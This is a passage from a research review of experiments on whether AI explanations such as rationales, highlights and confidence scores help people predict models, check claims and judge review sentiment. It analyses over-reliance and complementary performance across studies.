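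Poché and colleagues also explicitly told the simulators to reproduce the classifier's label even if they disagreed with it, which generally lowered the scores. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In a task of guessing people's professions from short biographies, two methods led to the same average score, 0.712, although one associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against being a dentist and gave little information about surgeons.

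On some other datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description. Since a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%, these simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. This is the failure of independence described earlier, and it makes 50% the wrong baseline for a balanced test.

A researcher can try to stop simulators from doing the task themselves instead of predicting the model by renaming the labels "Class 0" and "Class 1". The simulator then has to learn what each name means from the examples and explanations. But this creates a new kind of leakage. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only tells the simulator which real label each name stands for. It beat every other explanation, scoring 13.8 points above no explanation at all. When the real names were visible, its advantage was only 0.2 points.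 With renamed labels, explanations can therefore score higher because they reveal what the labels mean. Removing the label's name from the explanation wouldn't solve this, because a synonym would reveal the same information.

Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations. The clearest gains came on a task where the simulator had to choose between similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which is harder to do from general knowledge. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Stronger models might be much better at following the instruction to imitate a classifier, but they would also be better at labeling the reviews on their own, so this needs testing.

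### When explanations help a simulator

Explanations can help simulators much more on a task that depends on a document. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage, a small model's answer to the first question and sometimes an explanation of that answer, then predicted the small model's answer to the second question. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly matching answers from each kind of explanation.

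| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| A reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text that another model rewrote more fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
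| Influential single words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The results for single words and whole sentences are what one would expect when each claim comes with a document, since a word such as "physics" is hard to interpret alone. The rewritten explanations were more fluent than the fixed template that quoted the influential sentence, but they were far less useful.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So roughly three quarters of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model, and the rest may be specific to Llama.

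One example shows how this can happen. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted a date. After seeing reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, it correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". That remark would have helped a reader answer the question even if she knew nothing about the small model. In another case, reasoning about a poisoning led GPT-5-mini to change a correct prediction to "no answer".

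Swapping explanations between models in this way is a useful control, and a study of claim checking could use it by giving readers a rationale from a different model that had reached the same verdict. If that rationale helped readers predict the first model as much as the first model's own rationale did, the benefit would come from the facts in the rationale and not from insight into the model.

### What the simulator already knows

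A simulator's own knowledge distorts the two tasks in different ways. For ordinary reviews, a language model has roughly the same knowledge as an adult reader, and both will usually label "I laughed all the way home" correctly. But a simulator may be so confident in the right label that no explanation changes its prediction. The explanation can then look worthless, even though it might have helped a person trying to learn how the model behaves.

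In fact-checking, a language model that replaces a human reader may have far more factual knowledge than that reader, which can make its predictions worse. Suppose a fact-checking model wrongly labels "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" true, with the rationale that both prizes were for physics. The follow-up claim is "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry". A reader who knows little about Curie can follow the rationale and predict "false", which is probably the fact-checking model's answer. The language model replacing this reader will predict "true" if it fails to set aside its knowledge of the 1911 chemistry prize.

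When the fact-checking model is right, a knowledgeable simulator can predict its verdict without help, so a rationale with accurate facts adds little. A simulator that lacks the facts gains a lot, even if it learns only about Curie and not about the model. This may partly explain why Hong and Roth's weaker simulator gained twice as much on the yes/no questions as the stronger one. Switching to a better-informed simulator could therefore change a ranking of explanations, even if the explanations and the model stay the same.

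Researchers could measure this by asking each reader or simulator for its own answer to each item, separately from its prediction of the model, and scoring the predictions on items where its own answer differs from the model's. A reader who always predicts her own answer gets all of these wrong, so a good score would require some idea of how the model differs from her. On easy reviews, nearly all of these items will be the model's mistakes, but on many of the claims the model will be right and the reader wrong. An explanation that supplies the missing fact will still raise her score on those claims, so tests with claims would still need the swapped rationale.

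## Whether explanations help people check claims

Suppose a reader believes that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. A model labels the claim false, with a written rationale stating that Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry. The reader changes her answer to "false", so her decision accuracy goes up. She has learned a fact about Curie, which an encyclopedia would have taught her just as well, but perhaps nothing about the model.

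A rationale for the verdict "false" usually includes evidence about the claim itself, so when people answer more accurately after reading it, the reason is unclear. Researchers can narrow down the cause by giving another group the evidence without the rationale. If that group improves just as much, the evidence alone can explain the benefit. If people with the rationale do better, they may have gained insight into the model, but they may also have found the rationale easier to read or copied its verdict. A group that sees only the verdict would show how much people can improve by copying.

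### Evidence or rationale

Si and colleagues ran the main older experiment with such a comparison. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims from FoolMeTwice, half of them true. Every claim took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a rationale ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, both, or a contrastive explanation, which argues for "true" and for "false". The mid-2023 version of ChatGPT they used was much weaker than current models, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

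In Si and colleagues' study, people were right 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with the evidence paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's rationale. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the rationale. The rationale seems to have worked as a summary, helping readers about as much as nearly 1,900 words of evidence in less than half the time. Readers could have got these results without understanding ChatGPT any better, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict its verdicts.

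The results differ greatly between the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of people's own answers that were correct.

| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and rationale | 87% | 43% |
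| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its rationale judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. Since there were only two possible answers, the first group gave ChatGPT's wrong answer 65% of the time and the second group 51%. The rationale therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, and the remaining errors reflect how hard the claims were.

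People who read the rationales also did not achieve complementary performance. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 78% of the time if they had copied every one of the model's verdicts.

Whether people do better with the rationale or the paragraphs depends on how often the model is right. If it is right on a share $a$ of the claims, and readers behave as they did in this experiment, their accuracy is

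$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) \text{ with the rationale,} \qquad 0.79a + 0.54(1-a) \text{ with the paragraphs.}$$

The two are equal when $a$ is about 0.70. If the model were right 95% of the time, readers would score about 84% with rationales and 78% with paragraphs, but they would score 95% by copying its answers. This is a rough projection, since people might trust a better model more, and it relies on differences measured in small groups.

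No group in the experiment saw the verdict without reasons. Unlike the paragraphs, ChatGPT's rationale included its verdict, so some of the over-reliance may come from the verdict alone. Participants' comments suggest that both the verdict and the reasons played a part. Some found the rationale convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, while others said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

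When people who saw only the rationale caught an error, the most common reason (about 41% of cases) was that the rationale contradicted itself. For example, one true claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT repeated both facts but called the claim false. A careful reader can catch this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but would need outside knowledge to catch an error in a rationale that is logically valid and relies on an invented fact.

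Showing people the paragraphs along with the rationale didn't cancel the influence of a wrong rationale, though it should have helped with invented facts. Si and colleagues even added citations linking the rationale to particular paragraphs. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently did some reading, but their accuracy on ChatGPT's errors was only 43%. That wasn't reliably better than with the rationale alone, and it was lower than the 54% for people who had just the paragraphs.

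The paragraphs did not always contain all the evidence needed to check a claim. ChatGPT was right on 80% of the claims with complete evidence and 68% of the others. Its errors were therefore more common on the claims where readers were least able to catch them.

People also rejected correct rationales, and when they did, they most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One person, for example, accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz after remembering it from a tour of the prison.

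### Arguments for both answers

Compared with a single rationale, the contrastive explanation reduced over-reliance, raising people's accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong from 35% to 56%. But their accuracy on claims it got right fell from 87% to 73%, and ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong. At these rates, a single rationale gives better results once the model is right more than about 60% of the time.

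Readers who see arguments for and against a claim have to choose between them, and the wrong argument can be just as fluent. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT generated an argument for "true" in which he ranked third and an argument for "false" in which he ranked fifth, which is correct. A reader who doesn't have the record has no good way to choose. In about 42% of their comments, people said they chose the argument that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments had ended up supporting the same answer.

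Si and colleagues' contrastive explanation also left out ChatGPT's verdict, so they changed two things at once. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the answer visible in every condition, including one with no explanation. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, rather than claims. Most of the graduates couldn't solve the problems. Each condition had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong.

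| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | About 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | About 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | About 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | About 55% |

The column for wrong answers is calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against, so seeing both sides helps even when the verdict is shown. The benefit was small, though, and each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments.

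An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by about 5, so one-sided explanations may have carried a little information. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that they persuade people without informing them therefore seems too strong, although people shown the argument still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### When everyone can open the evidence

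In a pilot of their experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether claims were true or false. People read the evidence and ignored the AI. They didn't need the explanations because the evidence settled the question. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research" and limited people to five minutes per claim.

In the main experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims from DRUID, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. A mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, supplied the verdicts. The researchers chose claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong, and half of the verdicts came with a stated certainty above 50%. Participants could click to open two evidence documents.

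Some participants read a verdict explanation, which gave the reasons the model had called the claim true or false. Others read an uncertainty explanation, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how that affected the model's certainty. The remaining group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
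|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Average rating of helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated verdict, but neither kind reliably changed how often they used the AI, either when it was right or when it was wrong. They opened less evidence when given explanations, which apparently replaced some of the reading without making their decisions better or worse.

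The AI's stated certainty had a clearer effect. People used its verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low.

Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations quoting the evidence may avoid the over-reliance Si and colleagues found. This is plausible, because readers can compare a quotation with its source. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what effect the evidence had. The 39% here and the 65% in the earlier study aren't comparable either. People could choose "Do more research" to reject a wrong verdict without working out the right answer, and choosing it for a correct verdict was cautious but not an error. The experiment measured reliance on the AI much better than it measured success at checking claims.

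People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may lead people to check, but people may also lose trust after checking and finding a mistake.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also measured both trust and accuracy when people judged information that an AI had extracted from documents. They trusted the AI more when they had its explanations than when they had the full document or selected passages, but their overall accuracy was not reliably different.

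### Bad reasons for a right answer

A rationale can contain a mistake even when the verdict is right. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this. The study showed 68 people six questions each, with a model's answer and step-by-step rationale for each one. The questions came from StrategyQA, the yes/no dataset Hong and Roth also used.

One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model answered "no". The sound rationale placed Miami in Florida. The flawed one placed it in California, then on the Atlantic, and concluded that it isn't on the West Coast. Some rationales ended with a statement of confidence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", others with an expression of doubt, and others with neither.

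People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the rationale was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. The answer about Miami is correct with either rationale, so accepting it with the flawed one is not over-reliance. People who rejected it because the rationale mentioned California had noticed a real mistake but wrongly concluded that the answer was incorrect.

The added sentence contained no evidence, but it affected acceptance at least as much as the reasoning did. Acceptance was 96% when the model expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt, a difference of 12 points. A factual or logical error changed acceptance by 8 points. It made no reliable difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

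Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would. Their design can't establish this, because every group had access to a rationale. Many of the questions may have been too easy for participants to rely much on the rationale. For example, most adults know where Miami is and can judge the answer without help.

### Crowdworkers, journalists and word weights

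*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI that had mislabelled two of them. Some saw only the AI's rating, while others also saw either highlights and a readability score or a rationale based on the work of professional fact-checkers.

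With the AI, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. The journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. The crowdworkers' result is complementary performance, but it combines all three versions of the AI, including the one without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations caused the improvement.

The crowdworkers did best with rationales, and their accuracy in that group no longer differed reliably from the journalists'. But the group included only ten journalists, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Both highlights and rationales raised the crowdworkers' trust. Everyone followed the AI less on the two mislabelled items, and journalists followed it least. The researchers chose clearly true or clearly false items for this test, which made the AI's mistakes easier to notice than they would often be in practice.

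*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly reports the same experiment as the earlier paper. Both describe 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and 433 remaining participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent results. The later paper adds that accuracy varied more among people who had the rationales, although their median accuracy was higher. The rationales may have helped some readers much more than others.

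In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) tested mock-ups of five kinds of explanation on 180 people. Each person rated 12 political headlines on a four-point scale from false to true. Three kinds of explanation showed the weight of each word, and the other two showed social media comments or extracts from news articles. A control group saw only the fact-checker's verdict.

The researchers scored each rating by how close it came to the truth, with 4 as the best score. The control group averaged 3.24. Among the explanations, only a display of word weights in the style of a method called SHAP did reliably better, with an average of 3.49. A plainer, single-color display of the same weights averaged 3.21. Presentation therefore mattered, even though the two displays gave nearly the same information about the words.

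Lim and Perrault call their score "agreement with the fact-checker", but they calculated it from the true answers. The two measures are the same only if the fact-checker was always right, which seems to have been the case. Their experiment therefore can't show whether word weights would also have made people follow a wrong verdict.

### Verifiability

A common thread in these experiments is whether readers could tell that a verdict was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) puts this at the center of a general account. An explanation is verifiable, in this sense, to the extent that it lets a person check whether the model's answer is correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

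1. Complementary performance requires the person to correct some of the model's errors without rejecting too many of its right answers.
2. To do this, she has to judge whether the model is right about the item in front of her. Its average accuracy doesn't tell her that.
3. A description of how the model reached its answer seldom tells her either, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.
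4. An explanation that lets her check the answer does tell her.

Therefore, explanations help people make better decisions to the extent that they make answers easier to check.

Explanations can make it easy to check a factual answer drawn from a trusted source. If a model gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that supports this, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone, without knowing how the model found it. Fok and Weld therefore argue that an explanation of a single decision can be useful without being faithful.

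Premise 3 is the weakest, because a description of the model's process can sometimes expose an error. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think such obvious flaws are too rare to help much. The Miami example shows another difficulty, since reasoning with a real flaw can still reach the right answer.

Fok and Weld cite 29 comparisons from earlier studies as evidence. They judge that the explanation let people check the answer in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 others, they judge that the explanation did not let people check the answer, and none showed complementary performance. The remaining three, including the sentiment test by Bansal and colleagues, showed complementary performance, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which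 explanations were verifiable when the results were already available, which may have influenced their choices.

The later study by Si and colleagues partly supports the account. A rationale without the paragraphs gave readers little to check, and they made mistakes by relying on it. When the paragraphs were included, readers had a lot to check but still missed most of the errors. People need to be able to check a claim and also find checking worth the effort.

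### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. Many earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking the explanation, which was about as much work as doing the task.

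Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no notable difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, which took much longer to solve, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the correct exit more often than people shown only the suggested exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the mazes had to be harder than they thought for the path to help.

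In other experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

A little algebra captures the main idea. Suppose a reader values a right answer at $v$ and expects the model to be right with probability $a$. Accepting the model's answer is then worth $av$ to her on average. If she can find out the truth for certain at a cost $c$, that is worth $v - c$, so she should check when

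$$c < (1-a)\,v.$$

Without an explanation, $c$ is the cost $c_{\text{alone}}$ of working out the answer herself. With one, she can instead pay the cost $c_{\text{expl}}$ of checking it. The explanation changes her behavior only if

$$c_{\text{expl}} < (1-a)\,v \le c_{\text{alone}}.$$

A small maze takes little enough effort to solve alone that the highlighted path adds nothing. When the maze is large, solving it alone takes too much effort, but following the path doesn't. Higher pay raises $v$, which makes more effort worthwhile.

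The formula also suggests that checking becomes harder to justify as models improve. If a model is right 78% of the time, it is worth spending up to 22% of the value of a right answer on a check. At 95%, the limit is 5%. The same explanation might therefore get people to check a weak model but not a strong one. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy fixed, so their experiments don't test this.

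Accepting a wrong answer is not always a poor decision. Someone who judges 59% of claims correctly on her own is better off following a model that judges 78% correctly, if she has no easy way to check. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the model. By that standard, many of the people who accepted ChatGPT's errors in the study by Si and colleagues chose sensibly, though the usual measure counts them as over-relying.

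Mistakes are easier to find in explanations of maze answers than in explanations of claims, because a wrong path always crossed a wall and the explanation itself showed the error. The rationale about Charles Evans Hughes comes close to this because it contradicts itself. But a reader can find the mistake in the rationale that ranked Joe Torre third only by looking outside it.

### Checking the Curie claim

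If the model says it is false that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics, and explains only that her 1911 prize was in chemistry, a reader who doesn't know this has to trust the model. The explanation would look equally credible if the model had invented it. If it links to the official list of Curie's prizes, the reader can check it in seconds. The reader needs the whole list because a chemistry prize in 1911 rules out two physics prizes only if Curie didn't win a third prize.

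This link may still do little to reduce over-reliance, because searching for Curie's name finds the same list almost as quickly. Like a small maze, the claim takes little work even without an explanation. An explanation would save more work on the Rodney King claim, which needs evidence from two pages. If the rationale quoted and linked to the relevant sentence on each page, a reader would only have to confirm two facts and see how they fit together.

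A wrong verdict of "true" is harder to catch. The model could write that Curie won two Nobel Prizes and cite the 1903 prize in physics. Both statements are accurate, and a reader who opens only the cited entry will find that it matches. But they support only part of the claim, and to notice the error she has to ask what the other prize was for. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with mazes, where a highlighted path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Likewise, a bad argument for "true" doesn't prove that a claim is false.

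Even when checking works perfectly, readers may learn only about Curie. To find out whether they have also learned something about the model, researchers would have to ask them to predict its behavior, such as what verdict it would give if "Chemistry" were changed to "Physics" in the record. A model that uses the record should switch to "true", while one that doesn't use it might not.

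## Whether explanations help people judge sentiment

Checking a model's highlights on a review takes about as much effort as reading the review to see whether it is favorable. For most reviews, then, the explanation saves no work, as with the small mazes. An explanation can improve a reader's answer only if the review is too ambiguous for her to decide or she has misread it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation that a program computes from the text and the model's label can't raise the expected score of an ideal reader who already draws every useful conclusion from the text. Real readers can still benefit, because they overlook things. The proof doesn't cover a rationale that brings in a fact from outside the text.

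Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews, so their experiment mostly tested whether a model can help people avoid careless mistakes. Paid workers do make such mistakes, and those who stop reading early will mislabel reviews that open with praise and end in disappointment. Without help, workers labeled 82% of the beer reviews correctly in the main experiment, compared with 87% in the pilot.

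### Why the model should be about as good as the reader

Before running their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier ones on tasks such as predicting loan defaults, estimating house prices and detecting fake hotel reviews. In all seven with comparable figures, people did better with the model's help than without it, but the model alone did better still. None of the earlier experiments had found complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, and their designs made it hard to find.

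Suppose the model is right with probability $a$. The reader keeps a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Together they are right with probability $ak + (1-a)r$, which is higher than $a$ only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,(1-k).$$

To improve the results, she has to correct more answers than she spoils. Suppose she checks the model's answers on 50 reviews and keeps 95% of the right ones. If the model is right about 42 reviews, she spoils about two answers and has eight mistakes to find. If it is right about 48, she still spoils between two and three but has only two mistakes to find, so on average she makes the results worse even if she corrects both.

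Readers do best by ignoring a model that is much weaker than they are. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how well people did alone and picked items on which the model did about equally well. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, and people in the pilot tests got 67% of the law questions right.

Even if a reader and a model are equally accurate, they can correct each other only when they make different mistakes. If the model is right on 84% of reviews, the reader is right on 87%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 98% of the reviews.

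### Beer, books and law questions

About 100 people in each group labeled the same 50 beer reviews or the same 50 book reviews. The model was RoBERTa, and LIME chose the highlighted words.

| Group | What people saw with the review |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Confidence | The model's label and its confidence |
| One-sided | The same, with words that favored the model's label highlighted |
| Two-sided | The same, with words that favored the other label highlighted in a second color |
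| Adaptive | One-sided highlights when the model was confident, two-sided when it wasn't |
| Adaptive, expert | The same, but with phrases that one of the researchers had picked |

Highlights made little sense for the 20 law questions, which had four options each, so people read short arguments instead. One of the researchers condensed a prep book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. On all three tasks, people learned after each item whether they had been right. They also earned bonuses for accuracy, and for the reviews, the extra bonus required higher accuracy than they could reach by copying the model.

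Every group that had the model's help was more accurate than either people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the model's label and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. The same help produced a relative gain over unassisted accuracy of about 2% on the book reviews and 20% on the law questions.

No explanation reliably improved on the confidence group's accuracy. People who saw one-sided highlights on the beer reviews were 88% accurate, one percentage point below the confidence group. Highlighting the expert's phrases worked no better than highlighting LIME's words, so poor highlights probably weren't the main problem.

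The averages combine two opposite effects. One-sided explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, but people then had to find the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy didn't reliably rise.

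Book reviews were an exception to this pattern. When the model misjudged them, people who saw one-sided highlights did 5% better than people who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on books and learned to discount it. But they also write that the model's mistakes overlapped with people's more on books than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

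The model's confidence score was also a hard baseline to beat. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted it to match how often the model was right, and in each set of reviews seven of the model's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half. Readers who looked harder at those 25 reviews were therefore already checking nearly all the mistakes. Every group that saw explanations also saw the confidence score, and no group saw the label alone. The experiment shows that explanations added little to a good confidence score, but it doesn't test whether they help without one.

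People were still more likely to call the AI's assistance useful when it came with explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert's phrases called it useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gap was similar for book reviews (65% and 49%) and law questions (63% and 45%), although the researchers ran no significance tests on these ratings.

Some people may have gained time instead of accuracy. Of 409 comments that the researchers coded, 29 described using an explanation to read faster and 17 using it to check the model's reasoning. The paper doesn't test whether the highlights saved time.

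The feedback after every item may have helped people learn when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations, the combination tended to do better than this baseline with feedback (0.30 standard deviations, though the interval includes zero) and worse without it (−0.31). This support isn't independent, because 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from Bansal and colleagues. Also, no study varied the feedback itself. But if feedback does matter this much, explanations failed to beat confidence under favorable conditions.

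### Better explanations for the law questions

The result for the law questions may be due more to those explanations than to the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten law questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group read the expert explanations from the earlier experiment, and another read ChatGPT-5's own explanations.

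| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations beat its 60% accuracy. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and one-sided explanations rarely help people do both. ChatGPT-5's probabilities didn't help, probably because it often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

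Each group had only 20 students, and no group worked without the AI, so the study can't show complementary performance. It also gives little reason to expect the same result on reviews, because a law question requires several steps of reasoning that a good explanation can lay out, while a reader who has understood a review needs hardly any further steps to judge its sentiment.

### Graying out the odd words

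Highlights on reviews often include words that no reader would count as evidence, such as "this" or "movie". *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do better when a program grays these words out.

The researchers trained a BERT model on only 200 movie reviews to keep its accuracy to about 85%, while the best models reached almost 95%. LIME picked the ten most important words in each review, colored blue for positive and red for negative. A second, very simple model learned from people's choices which words they considered relevant, and the other highlighted words turned gray. People then judged 20 reviews, half of which the BERT model had mislabeled.

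In the first study, with 118 people, two groups trained the filter themselves on ten reviews. One group wrote down relevant words, and the other agreed or disagreed with the words LIME had highlighted. A control group saw ordinary highlights. Neither filter reliably changed accuracy or over-reliance. Participants who wrote down words listed only 11 on average, nearly all of them positive, and their filters sometimes grayed out useful words such as "best". Both filter groups found the task more mentally demanding than the control group did, but rated the AI as more useful.

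The second study, with 161 people, used the same filter for everyone, based on whether a majority had agreed or disagreed with LIME's words. The filter helped when each participant got a different random set of reviews. The middle two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracy and over-reliance that Lai and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
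| Accuracy when the model was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| Highlighted words that favored the correct label when the model was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |

Nearly all the benefit came from reviews the model had mislabeled, which were far more common in the test than they would be in normal use. If people behaved the same way when the model had its usual accuracy of 85%, filtering would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%.

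Two things limit this result. Other groups in the second study judged the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first, and the filter again didn't help them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, because people's mistakes in the first study were concentrated on two of its reviews. Random sets are better evidence about reviews in general, but the benefit evidently depends on which reviews people judge. The study also had no group without highlights. Ordinary highlights may have misled people, and the filter may only have partly corrected this.

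### What the filter hides

One favorable review in the study praised a song by the young Deanna Durbin. The model classified the review as negative, and its highlights marked words such as "this" and "to" as signs of a negative review. A filter that grays out these words helps a reader who wants the right label. But for a reader who wants to know how the model works, the filter hides the most important fact, which is that the model was counting meaningless words.

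*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) objects to this whole approach because adjusting explanations until people find them intuitive may produce justifications that win trust without describing what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports from experiments with image models that making explanations more plausible doesn't by itself make them more faithful.

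Lai and colleagues accept that there is a tension, but reply that they grayed out the odd words instead of deleting them, so a reader can still see which words the model used. When faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, they recommend keeping the original highlights and adding marks to the relevant words. They also suggest that the gray words may help people catch errors by showing where the model's reasons differ from a person's.

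This is a fair defense of the filter as an aid to decisions, but a weaker one of the filter as an explanation, because a gray word presumably no longer shows which label it favored. A word can matter to the model for reasons a reader hasn't thought of, as "problems" did in the product reviews that Qu and colleagues studied. If the filter grayed out such a word, the reader would miss a real pattern in the model's decisions.

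The filter also left more colored words supporting the correct label, so people could have done better just by following the colors. In both studies, people with filtered highlights reported a better understanding of how the AI made its predictions. Neither study tested whether they could predict the AI's label for a new review, so they may have understood it less well than people who saw unfiltered highlights, such as "this" in red.

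### A reader who already sees both sides

For "The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, but I laughed all the way home", a reader can see at once that the review is mixed. If she also sees that it comes out favorable, no explanation can improve her answer. If she hesitates, the kinds of explanation differ in what they offer:

- A highlight on "laughed" repeats something she has read. It may tip her toward "positive", but a model that wrongly chose "negative" could highlight "thin" and "tired" and tip her the other way.
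- Highlights on both sides show her the conflict she has already noticed, without showing how to resolve it.
- A confidence of 60% tells her that the model found the review close too, so she might read it again.
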